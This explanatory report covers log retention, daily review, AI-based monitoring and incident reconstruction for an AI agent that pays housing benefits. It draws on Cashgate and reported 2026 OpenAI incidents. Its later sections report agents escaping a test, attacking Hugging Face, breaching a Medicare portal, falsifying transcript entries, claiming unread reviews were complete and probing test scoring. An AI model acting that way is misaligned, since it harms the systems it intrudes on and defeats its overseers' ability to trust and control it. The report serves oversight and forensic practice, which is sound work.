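Suppose the office keeps everything for six months. On 12 January 2027 the agent reads a letter about a household's rent and enters 86 a week instead of the correct 68. The household receives 18 a week too much and doesn't complain. The treasury pays what the agent orders, so its payment list matches the log every day. In January 2028 a clerk notices the wrong rent during the household's annual review and asks for 936 back. The claimant insists that the letter gave the right figure. The paper letter is missing, and the office deleted the action record and the transcript in July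 2027, so it cannot show whether the claimant or the agent made the mistake, or find other households whose rent the agent misread in the same week.

Much better-equipped organisations also discover incidents late. The altered SolarWinds software went out from March 2020, about nine months before the attack became public in December. Australia learned of an incident involving its Medicare portal only after 84 days, so logs deleted after 90 days would have left investigators at most six days to ask for copies. The American Hospital Association (2024) advised hospitals to store logs for a year if they have the space, and warned against finding out during an incident that they had not kept them long enough.

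For the benefits office, a year is slightly too short, because a mistake made just after one annual review may not surface until the next. Fifteen months leaves time to finish the review and copy the transcripts. Action records should last longer, because disputes about money can reach a court years later. If national law allows six years for such claims, seven years is a reasonable period.

| Records | Keep for | Space needed | What the office loses afterwards |
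| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain heads and notes of deletions | Permanently | Under 1 MB a decade | The means to show that surviving records are unchanged |
| Action records | 7 years | 26 GB | What the agent did, when and to whom |
| Transcripts, each message stored once | 15 months | 46 GB | What the agent had read, and the reasons it gave |

With the hashes, this schedule takes up about 72 gigabytes and fits on the old PC. If the program stored every request in full, the transcripts alone would need 456 gigabytes.

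After a transcript expires, the office can still use the hash in the action record to check a copy that the ministry or a claimant's lawyer has kept. The office loses more when the seven years end. The treasury may have its own record of a payment, but nobody else has a record of the agent's look-ups, so the office can no longer find out whether the agent opened files without a reason.

When a claimant complains or an investigation begins, the manager should stop the scheduled deletion of everything about that case, including any copies the ministry holds, until the case closes. The fifteen months should run from the last action in a task. Zheng and Yang examined a month of activity on a working system and found that most tasks were short but a few lasted for weeks. If the office counted from the first message, it could delete the beginning of a long task while the end was still inside the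 retention period.

### What the American and European rules require

The United States recently shortened its retention period for federal logs. The earlier rule was OMB's *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), known as M-21-31. It required agencies to keep almost every kind of log for 30 months, counting both active and cold storage. The same period applied to records of changes to administrators' passwords and records of devices moving between Wi-Fi points. The main exception was full copies of network traffic, which agencies had to keep for only 72 hours.

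That uniform period was expensive. At the 70 terabytes a day that one agency in GAO's audit expected, 30 months of logs would come to about 64,000 terabytes. According to Federal News Network, the data became costly to maintain, and agencies needed new tools to make sense of them. Vought replaced the rule with memorandum M-26-14, which cut the period to 6 months searchable and 12 months retrievable. Staff can use searchable data immediately, while retrievable data may first need extra steps, such as copying an old file back from an archive.

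The new memorandum, M-26-14, is not entirely consistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its minimum requirements call for six months, but its scoring system requires only three for Level 3 ("Advanced"), the highest level with a deadline. An agency could therefore reach Level 3 and still miss the minimum. Young had also required agencies at the first tier above zero to check their logs against hashes throughout the retention period and to alert staff when logging stopped unexpectedly. M-26-14 does not require regular hashing until Level 3.

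A district office has no reason to copy the shorter American period. The old rule failed because of the volume of records, but 30 months of the benefits office's action records would take up only about 9 gigabytes. The distinction between searchable and retrievable records is more useful. Help Net Security reports that CISA treats it as one of the most important storage decisions, and adds a third category of records that nobody may alter because they may serve as evidence. The office could keep six months of action records searchable by a clerk, store older months as compressed files on the same disk, and keep a copy of each month under a deletion lock.

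The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives six months as the minimum time that providers, who develop the system, must keep the logs they control. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both periods must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change them. Six months would be hard to defend for an agent whose mistakes surface at an annual review. None of these three articles requires hashes or any other way to detect changes to the logs.

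These duties do not apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Union has moved the date for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 in listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The listed fields include access to essential services, which probably covers an agent that decides benefit claims. Systems already in use before their date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An office outside the Union can ignore these dates, though it could ask a supplier that sells in the Union for the same logging functions.

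### Laws that pull in opposite directions

Vought notes that keeping logs for a year does not release agencies from their records schedules, the official lists of how long to keep each kind of public record. Many countries have similar rules. In South Africa, a public body may not destroy a public record without written authority from the National Archivist. An office there that deletes its agent's log after fifteen months to save space could be breaking the law, even if nobody ever needed the log.

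Data-protection law, however, generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than the purpose requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that log designers have to balance completeness against keeping as little personal data as possible. Possible future use is a poor reason to spend seven years storing transcripts that mention claimants' illnesses and debts.

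The two kinds of law conflict less than they seem to. South Africa's data-protection act lets a body keep personal data for as long as another law requires. Where a body has used the data to decide something about a person, such as whether to grant a benefit, and no other rule sets a period, it must keep the data long enough for that person to have a reasonable chance to ask for it. The office can list a period and a reason for each kind of record in a one-page schedule, which the manager sends to the national archives for approval and shows to the data-protection regulator. If the regulator finds fifteen months too long, the office could keep transcripts for only six months when the task changed nothing.

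### Deleting records without breaking the chain

The office can delete the oldest records and the rest can still be checked, provided it keeps the hash of the last deleted record. In the earlier example, payments of 120, 450 and 300 produced hashes of 337, 927 and 124. If the office deletes the first two payments but keeps 927, an auditor can still calculate 31 × 927 + 300 = 29,037, divide by 997 and get a remainder of 124, which matches the witnessed head. It is best to delete up to a head that the audit office already holds, such as the last one of a month, because the audit office then knows the number of the last deleted record.

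An auditor must also be able to tell an approved deletion from a theft of records. Before deleting anything, the log computer should add an entry such as "deleting records 1 to 104,000, schedule item 2, approved by the manager and the audit office". The evening's chain head then covers that entry. If the power fails during the deletion, the technician can see from the entry that it was under way and finish it.

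Sometimes the office has to remove one record from the middle of the log, for example because the agent copied a medical detail into it. Later checks will still pass only if the chain uses each record's hash in place of its text. The office can then delete the text and leave the 32-byte hash where it was. The same method lets the office delete a day's records except the few in a disputed case.

The program should add a long random value to each record before hashing it, and the office should delete that value when it deletes the record's text. Otherwise, someone could still guess a short record from the hash that remains.

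Copies elsewhere are harder to delete. Nobody can erase one month from a write-once disc, and a seven-year deletion lock keeps transcripts for the full seven years, so each lock should match the retention period of the records it protects. The office can also encrypt each month's transcripts with a separate key and destroy that key when their retention period ends, which makes every copy unreadable. The keys must be independent of each other. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every record its own key so that an operator can show an auditor three records out of a thousand, but they derive all the keys from one master secret. Anyone who still has that secret can recreate a destroyed key and read the record.

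### How records disappear early

The schedule has no effect until someone configures the software to follow it. On many Linux systems, the standard settings start a new log file each week and keep only the last four. On many Windows computers, the security log holds 20 megabytes, or two days of the office's action records, before it overwrites its oldest entries. Once a month, the manager should ask to see the oldest record in the log and compare its date with the schedule, which doesn't require understanding any of the settings.

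The disk can also fill up much sooner than budgeted. If the agent gets stuck and repeats one request every second, it produces 86,400 action records a day and, with transcripts, about 1.9 gigabytes. A warning at 80 per cent full would then leave about ten days before the disk fills. The technician comes only once a fortnight, so the warning has to go to the manager. Transcripts should have their own disk or partition so that they cannot crowd out the action records. If the space for action records runs out anyway, the log computer stops replying "stored" and payments wait.

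Disks fail even when nobody makes a mistake. Backblaze, an American storage company, runs hundreds of thousands of hard disks, and about 1 to 2 per cent of them fail in a typical year. At 1.5 per cent a year, a disk has a 10 per cent chance of failing within the schedule's seven years. The office's disks will probably fail more often, because Backblaze keeps its disks in cooled rooms with steady power.

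A solid-state drive can lose data after a year or so without power if it is worn and warm, so it is a bad choice for a copy kept in a cupboard. Recordable DVDs may last a decade or two, and less in a hot, damp room. Thermal paper, which shops use for receipts, can fade within a few years, and some glues speed this up. If the manager prints the chain heads on thermal slips and pastes them into the register, they could become unreadable before anything else, even though they are the only thing the office means to keep permanently. Ordinary ink or toner on plain paper avoids the problem.

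The office should copy its archive to a new disk every four or five years and check the new copy against the witnessed heads before discarding the old one. If two copies disagree, the office can check both the same way, since only an intact copy will produce the head that the witness recorded.

People also delete records without permission, often for ordinary reasons. A technician who needs 20 gigabytes for an update may remove last year's transcripts because they look like clutter. An agent with access to them could do the same if a clerk asked it to free up space. M-26-14 requires "two-gate approvals" for retiring old logs, but only at Level 4, its highest. The district office can adopt a version of this immediately by allowing only the manager to delete from the log computer, and only after the audit office has agreed by text message.

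A backup that nobody has ever restored may be empty. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted the company's main database. The regular backups had been failing because they used the wrong version of a program, and the warning emails never reached staff. GitLab recovered most of the data only because someone had made a separate copy about six hours earlier for another purpose.

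Four times a year, the manager should fetch the outside copy, open it on a computer other than the log computer, and pick one day. Someone then decrypts that day's records, counts them, recalculates the chain head and compares it with the register. The check takes perhaps an hour and also shows whether the office still has the right key.

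## Reviewing the log so that misbehaviour is noticed

The log computer holds correct records of the unapproved account change in case 20417 and the payment that followed. But if the new account belonged to a stranger and nobody read those records until the household complained in December, the money would probably be gone.

### A routine for one clerk

The district office could give one clerk two hours each morning to review the previous working day's log. The clerk should not approve the agent's changes or know the administrator password, and should work on a copy of the records from the log computer. The times below are guesses and assume the technician has installed programs to produce the lists.

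| Check | What the clerk does | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | Recalculates it and compares the result with the last witnessed head | 5 |
| Gaps | Looks for missing sequence numbers and silent periods | 10 |
| Payments | Investigates differences between the log and the treasury's list | 20 |
| Exceptions | Reads a few short lists of risky or unusual actions | 30 |
| Sample | Compares 50 records, picked at random, with the case files | 50 |

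The clerk checks the chain first because there is little point in reading records that someone has altered. If the heads don't match, they stop and fetch the manager.

A missing sequence number means that a record has disappeared since the program numbered it. A period without records can mean that the program stopped recording, and the numbers may then continue without a gap. The agent normally acts every few seconds, so ten minutes without a record needs an explanation. About twice a week the explanation will be a power cut, which someone should note in a book at the time. The agent may also have had no work, so the program should write a "still running" entry every five minutes. This adds 96 short records a day and makes any longer period without records suspicious.

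The program should match each payment in the log to the treasury's records by reference, amount and receiving account, then list any that differ or appear in only one of the two. Comparing totals alone would miss a payment that went to the wrong account. A bank statement is better evidence that the money left, so the clerk should also check the log against one whenever the treasury can supply it, perhaps once a month. The clerk could also telephone five households a week and ask whether their money arrived.

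Each day, the clerk should write down what they checked, what they found and what they did about it. Without these notes, an investigator can't tell whether the clerk missed a warning or had a good reason to dismiss it. Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reports that AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, had no policy for logging events and did not document its analysis of every security issue.

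### Exception reports

An exception report lists only the actions that meet a particular rule. The benefits office could start with six, and the last column gives invented figures for a typical day:

| List | Rule | Lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New accounts | Any change of bank account number | 5 |
| Shared accounts | One account receives money for two or more households | 3 |
| Repeat payments | A second payment on a case within a week, or any payment after a refusal | 4 |
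| Higher payments | A payment at least 10 per cent above the household's last one | 8 |
| Odd hours | Any action outside working hours | 0 |
| Unexplained look-ups | The agent opens a file when it has no task on that case | 10 |

The supervisor signs the list of new accounts before any money goes to them, so the clerk only has to check that every change has a signature. The list of actions outside working hours will usually be empty, but it would include deletions like those Malawian officials made then, which no exception report caught.

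The clerk can review thirty lines in about half an hour. If the rules flagged 200, the clerk would soon start skimming, and the manager should then tighten whichever rule raises the most false alarms. But even well-chosen rules flag only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody anticipated. For example, an agent that told claimants the wrong appeal deadline would break none of these six rules.

### What a random sample finds

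A random sample can turn up problems that nobody thought of, though it often takes a while. Suppose 10 of the day's 5,000 actions are improper and the clerk reads 50 records. Each record has a 99.8 per cent chance of being proper, so the chance that all 50 are proper is 0.998 to the power of 50, or about 90.5 per cent, and the clerk finds at least one improper action about 9.5 per cent of the time. If the agent continues like this for 20 working days, the clerk reads 1,000 records, and the chance of finding at least one rises to about 86 per cent.

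| Improper actions per day | Chance of finding one in a day | Chance over 20 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 18% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 50 | 39% | Over 99.9% |

So sampling works better for catching faults that recur. If the agent diverts only one payment, the clerk has a 1 per cent chance of picking that record, and later samples can't include it because they come from later days.

Even after a month without findings, many actions could still be improper. If 1,000 records in a row are proper, the clerk can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 15 actions a day are improper, which could still mean more than 3,000 a year.

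These figures assume that the clerk recognises every improper action they read. A record that reads "changed rent to 86, accepted" looks fine until somebody compares it with the claimant's letter, and in this office four letters in ten may be missing. If the clerk recognises only half of the improper actions they read, the 20-day chance of noticing misbehaviour falls from 86 to 63 per cent. The manager can measure the share the clerk recognises by planting a few improper actions on test cases each month and counting how many of those in the sample the clerk reports. The clerk should report a missing letter as a finding rather than skip to the next record.

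The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot predict which records the clerk will read. If the clerk always reads the first 50 records of the day, an agent that learned this could misbehave unnoticed after about the first five minutes of each morning. The clerk should choose the sample only after the witness has received the evening's head, because by then nobody can alter the chosen records without being detected. To read one record in a hundred, the clerk can draw a slip numbered from 1 to 100 from an envelope, start at that record and read every hundredth one after it.

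A plain sample wastes much of the clerk's time, since about 36 of the 50 records would be look-ups. The clerk would do better to read every twentieth change to a case file, which gives 30 records, and add ten messages and ten look-ups. If the ten improper actions are all changes to case files, the daily chance of finding one rises from 9.5 to about 40 per cent. The clerk would be much less likely to notice the agent opening files it shouldn't, which is one reason to have an exception report for look-ups.

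The new sample leaves out payments because the office already checks every one. If ten actions on the same day were improper, the clerk would have to read about 1,300 records chosen at random to be 95 per cent sure of catching at least one, which would take almost 22 hours at a minute each. Matching all 400 payments with the treasury's list takes 20 minutes and finds every mismatch, even if there is only one. But a payment can match and still be wrong, for example if the agent misread a household's rent. The office should check every payment and every new bank account, which together make up about 8 per cent of the agent's actions, and sample the rest.

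### Using another AI system to read the log

A second AI system could read all 5,000 records overnight. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, uses AI to review its own agents' records. *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, from Business Today, describes software that looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity and reviewer models that examine its reasoning and tool use. Other agents can then read the whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

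OpenAI tested the system on records from July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In those records, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a live incident in September, it raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

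These are OpenAI's own figures, and the July replay was a fairly easy test because the company already knew what had happened. The September alert is better evidence. But the speed of two alerts doesn't show how many incidents the system misses or how often it raises a false alarm. Outsiders who don't know a search's error rate also can't say how reassuring it is when the search finds nothing. For example, Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checked hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

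Smyth and colleagues found that agents often left files unread and then claimed a complete review, and an AI reviewer may do the same with log records. The office's program should therefore send the records in small batches, require a verdict for each sequence number and count the verdicts. The reviewer should run on a different model from the agent, since the same model may repeat the agent's misreading. It should also be unable to change records or dismiss alerts, because a claimant's letter or one of the agent's own messages could contain text that misleads it.

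The clerk can use the reviewer's results only if there are few enough false alarms to read through. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 per cent of improper actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of proper ones. On a day with ten improper actions, it flags eight of them and about 50 proper ones, which takes the clerk about an hour to read. Roughly one flag in seven is real, far better than the clerk would do by reading records at random. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the clerk would need more than four hours to read about 250 false flags. Nobody knows the true rates for a benefits log, so the office should measure them with planted records before it relies on the reviewer. Even OpenAI and Anthropic have a lot to follow up. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reports that they are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which are not known to have caused tangible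 harm.

The cost of review depends on how much the reviewer reads. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 graphics processors. A day of the district office's action records is about five billion times smaller, or around 2.5 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading them would cost $2.50 a day, or $625 a year. Reading the transcripts would cost ten times as much even if the program stored each message only once, so the reviewer should open them only for new bank accounts and for records it has already flagged.

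The ministry could instead run an open-weight model as the reviewer on its rented server at night, when the agent is idle. This might cost nothing extra, and no other company would see the claimants' details. The clerk should keep reading a small random sample of the records the reviewer passed, since that is the only way to learn what it misses in real cases.

### The Medicare statistics portal

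OpenAI reviewed its old records and discovered an intrusion into an Australian government website nearly eight weeks after it happened. The website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, publishes figures on the use of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the scheme, had not noticed the intrusion either.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

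| Australian time, 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | Its staff begin to test whether the reported weakness is real |
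| 15 September | They confirm it and report the incident to the national cyber security centre |
| 24 September | The government announces the incident |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for public reports of security flaws. The company said that a model, without an account or password, had made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patients' records and offered to provide supporting evidence. Services Australia first asked the company for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by the Guardian.

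The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The Australian National Audit Office had already rated Services Australia's arrangements for handling such incidents "partly effective" in its 2024 *Audit snapshot*.

There appears to be no public account of what Services Australia's own logs held. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on 25 September that neither side had released the agent's activity logs and that Services Australia had not responded to a request for comment. Cyprus Mail reported that the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review in November but did not release the full report.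 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Services Australia was one of the bodies that carried out the review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

The agency's logs may not have recorded the agent's requests, or they may have recorded them without anyone noticing. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, which is consistent with either explanation.

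Even a careful reader of those logs might have seen nothing odd. Martin found that the portal's archived code sent visitors to an entry point that required no login. If the agent only followed that route, its requests would have looked much like any other visitor's. OpenAI described something more serious in its email. The agency's staff confirmed that the weakness existed, but their confirmation doesn't establish everything the agent did with it.

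The agent belonged to an outside organisation, so the case cannot show how well an office would notice misbehaviour by its own agent. Services Australia had no action log for this agent and could at best have picked out its requests among those of other visitors. OpenAI had detailed records, as the district office does for its benefits agent, but it found the intrusion only after the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to search back through billions of test and training runs. The district office could likewise store a complete record of a diverted payment and not read it until another incident prompted a search.

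OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell Services Australia. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to pass on partial information. Infobae reports that OpenAI later warned the government of New South Wales within 48 hours about another improper access, and that Kwon credited live monitoring for the speed. If the benefits clerk finds a suspicious payment, they should phone the manager that morning, before they know who is to blame. The manager can then suspend the agent's payments and call the treasury.

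Outsiders may notice a problem before the clerk does. This happened at Services Australia, where an outsider's email about a weakness went unread for almost 36 hours and staff began testing the weakness only after the weekend. The district office's letters should give a telephone number for complaints about payments, and the clerk should read new complaints each morning before opening the log.

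## Reconstructing what the agent did

At 3 p.m. on 9 December 2026, the household in case 20417 calls the district office because its November housing benefit never arrived. The treasury's list shows that the 152.00 went to the account ending 7731 on 17 November. Three more payments, each meant for a different household, have gone to the same account since then, the last at 10:40 that morning. The four payments total 608.00. The clerk who reviews the log has been ill for a month, and nobody has taken over the work.

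### The order of work

Staff must first stop the agent, because it is still ordering payments. The manager asks the treasury to refuse its orders, and the technician disables its account and unplugs its server from the network but leaves the server on, because switching it off would clear its memory, which may hold a half-finished order. The manager halts every scheduled deletion and asks the ministry to stop the model, keep any copy it has of the model's messages and record the exact version. A clerk then issues urgent payments by hand.

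The next step is to copy the disks, before anyone opens a file. The manager first texts the log computer's current chain head and last record number to the audit office, so any later change to Wednesday's records will show. A technician from another district, who has no part in running the agent, then copies the complete disks of the log computer and the agent's server while the manager watches. Copying 100 gigabytes might take an hour on an old PC. They make two copies, hash each one and write the hashes in the bound register. One copy goes into a sealed envelope, and all later work uses the other.

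The register also needs a line for every person who handles a disk, with the date and time. Lawyers call this record the chain of custody. Without it, the other side can argue that the disk in court is not the disk from the office.

The investigator then recalculates the hash chain, compares it with each head the audit office holds, and finds the last evening head that matches. Nobody has changed the records before that head since the audit office received it. The later records may also be genuine, but there is no independent proof of that. The head that the manager sent at three o'clock on Wednesday afternoon doesn't provide it, because someone may have altered that day's records beforehand.

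The timeline has one row for each event, with its time and source. It includes power cuts, logins, the technician's visits and any opening of the manager's envelope, as well as the agent's actions. Sequence numbers give the order of the agent's actions even when the clock was wrong. To correct the times, the investigator compares the logged times of a few payments with the treasury's times for the same references. If the log is 40 minutes behind in every case, the investigator adds 40 minutes to the time on every record from that period.

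The investigator can now check the timeline against other parties' records. The office can match every payment with the treasury's list, but a telecom company may agree to look up only a few messages. If the investigator picks 100 messages at random from the company's records and finds them all in the log, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of the company's messages are missing from the log. If 3 per cent were missing, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5 per cent.

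The last task is to write down which periods and actions the office cannot reconstruct. "No other households were affected" is a much broader claim than "we searched the treasury's list from 1 September to 9 December and found no other payment to this account". The agent should stay off until the office at least knows how the four bank account numbers changed.

### Malawi's deleted payments

In 2013, in a fraud that didn't involve AI, people stole money from Malawi's government by having it pay companies for goods and work that nobody supplied. Someone then deleted the records of many of these payments from the accounting system. Malawians call the fraud Cashgate, and the main account of it is Baker Tilly's *Report on Fraud and Mismanagement of Malawi Government Finances* (2014). Britain paid the accountancy firm to investigate for Malawi's auditor general.

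The accountant general's staff first noticed irregularities in a routine report on budget exceptions, then looked further and found that large sums seemed to be missing. The deletions had raised no alarm. Of the 598 deleted lines, 259 were deleted between ten at night and seven in the morning, but the department ran no report that would have listed them. Andrews (2025), in *Malawi’s Cashgate Scandal*, a Harvard teaching case, writes that a 2009 review had already warned that the system had no fraud alerts and let in anyone with a user name and password.

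A more basic check, comparing the accounts with the bank statement every month, would probably have caught the thefts sooner. Payments deleted from the accounts would still have appeared on the statement as cheques with no matching entry. The accountant general's department had not made that comparison since April 2012. Its accountants believed they could do it only inside the accounting system, and Baker Tilly suggested doing it by hand until the software could do it.

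Soft-Tech, the company that had installed the system, identified the 598 deleted lines for July to September 2013. These represented 151 transactions, because one payment could take up as many as five lines. The auditors then used the bank's records to reconstruct the transactions.

The Reserve Bank of Malawi, which held the government's accounts, first gave the auditors statements that its staff had extracted with no auditor present. The auditors asked for the same data again and supervised the extraction. When they compared the two sets, they found a few missing transactions and different opening and closing balances. The cause may have been innocent, but they would have missed the differences if they had accepted the first set. The district office faces the same risk if the technician who ran the agent also makes the only copy of its log.

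The supervised data contained 368,526 transactions from 11 main accounts over 15 months. The auditors selected every payment above 90 million kwacha, along with repeated payments of the same amount between 12.5 million and 90 million. They narrowed the resulting 501 transactions to 352. They collected images of the cheques for these, the names of the people who had signed them and, where possible, screenshots showing which bank employees had approved the payments.

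To follow the money further, they had to learn from the commercial banks who had opened the accounts that received it and who had withdrawn the cash. Seven of the 11 Malawian banks refused at first because of client confidentiality. The auditor general then served all seven with subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. Five complied, and a sixth did after a court order. A district office cannot issue subpoenas, so its manager should bring in the audit office or the police as soon as the trail leads to a bank account.

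Ministries could not produce invoices or contracts for the deleted payments, and most of the business owners who had received money said they had never bid for government work. Power cuts kept interrupting the auditors as they tried to extract data from the accounting system.

*Report on Fraud and Mismanagement of Malawi Government Finances* (National Audit Office Malawi, 2014), Baker Tilly's follow-up seven months later, matched 104 paid cheques to deleted entries. The cheques were worth 6.9 billion kwacha, very roughly $15 million, and had gone to 39 companies. For another 22 deleted payments, nobody had cashed a cheque. The auditors also found 32 cheques that looked just like the fraudulent ones but whose entries were still in the accounts. An investigator who looked only at deletions would have missed almost a quarter of the suspect cheques.

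Whoever deleted the large payments had removed whole blocks of lines, and the auditors thought this had accidentally deleted some small, genuine payments too. The benefits investigator should therefore search for everything that resembles the four known payments, whether or not anyone has tampered with the records.

The auditors had less success with older deletions. They restored backup copies of several ministries' accounts from a hard disk, using a virtual computer they had to set up with software more than ten years old. In the accounts of the Office of the President and Cabinet, 109 numbers were missing from the sequence of journal entries, apparently from before the months that Soft-Tech had examined. The auditors could not say whether these were deletions. A hash chain with witnessed heads would have settled that question. They also could not easily prove that the data on the disk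 were authentic, because the disk's chain of custody was unclear.

The investigation began in October 2013 and had produced 53 case files by September 2014. It examined only a six-month period and left out more than 500 other government bank accounts. The first report named no suspects, to avoid prejudicing trials. Andrews writes that many observers dismissed it as a cover-up because it withheld the names and left out earlier periods. The auditors had a good reason to withhold names, but the choice of dates is harder to defend when there are signs of older deletions. An investigator should explain that choice in the report.

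After the thefts came to light, the government shut down the accounting system for a time and wrote cheques by hand. Baker Tilly did not examine those cheques, which left a further gap. Payments that the district office's clerk makes by hand after 9 December also need checking.

### Who used the password

The deleted lines carried the user names of four people. The IT administrator had given administrator rights to all four. The system's records showed only which user names had been used, and Baker Tilly could not confirm that those four people had deleted anything, because staff commonly shared passwords or got hold of one another's. The auditors understood that the four had since faced charges.

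The auditors could link people to the money much more firmly. Cheques had signatures, and the banks had papers for each account holder and often evidence of who had withdrawn the cash. The auditors needed the banks' records to trace who had taken the money, although Germany's ambassador said at the time that the computer system seemed to make this possible.

In the district office, four people and the agent shared the administrator account until the agent got its own. The separate account narrows down who changed the bank account number in case 20417, but it does not prove that the agent did it, because anyone who learns the agent's password can act under its name. The ministry may help if it has kept the messages between the model and the office's program. If the agent made the change at 09:14:07 on 17 November, the model must have requested it just before. If the ministry's copy is complete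 and contains no such request, somebody or something else used the agent's account.

Even with a matching request, the investigator knows only that the agent made the change. A clerk may have told it to, or it may have acted on a forged letter. The transcript is the best place to look for evidence of either.

Two of the methods from Malawi work less well on an agent. The auditors interviewed suppliers, whom a court could question again. An investigator can ask the agent to explain its actions, but the model's reports are often wrong. The auditors could also look for whoever had gained from the theft, but an agent can misdirect money without anyone having planned to profit. The account ending 7731 may belong to an honest claimant whose number the agent copied into four other files. Until the investigator has the bank's information about the account holder, the office should not call the four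 payments fraud.

### What OpenAI and METR could establish

OpenAI had far more detailed records than Malawi's auditors had when it investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but it still needed another organisation's records to learn that its agents were responsible.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and a day later its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents had stored the files. Willison (2026) calls this discovery his favourite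 detail of the story in his blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

OpenAI had earlier chances to understand what its agents were doing. On 27 June its responders traced unusual network activity to agents that were leaving one another messages during a test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal system. They took the system offline, preserved its storage and blocked the weaknesses they knew of. Tests resumed on 7 July, before OpenAI had worked out what the agents were doing, and the events that led to the attack began the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings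 that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI later invited three outside researchers to spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their two main sources: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. From these, the researchers established that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also traced the events day by day and identified the agents that had coordinated the others. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test's scoring worked.

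OpenAI gave the researchers free access to its models, and they used about $400,000 worth. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person would need about 50 hours to read one million, so the researchers left most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect that they missed other errors. The agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, so the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

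The researchers had to ask more than once for enough data. OpenAI's first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data were incomplete, the company searched for agents that had interacted with the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. An investigator in a benefits office could make the same mistake by requesting only records that look suspicious. Requesting every record from a period and then searching them is better.

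To test how complete their data were, the researchers also picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts lacked small pieces, the researchers had a bit over 90 per cent of that activity. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

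The records left some questions open. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified entries, though every case the researchers found was small and easy to spot. The researchers found no agent that had deleted messages or edited its transcript afterwards, but they could not rule this out. By 19 July agents had administrator rights over the system that stored the messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. If a witness had held a hash of the messages from 13 July, the researchers could have checked whether anyone had altered them that week. They also never learned why a large group of agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July.

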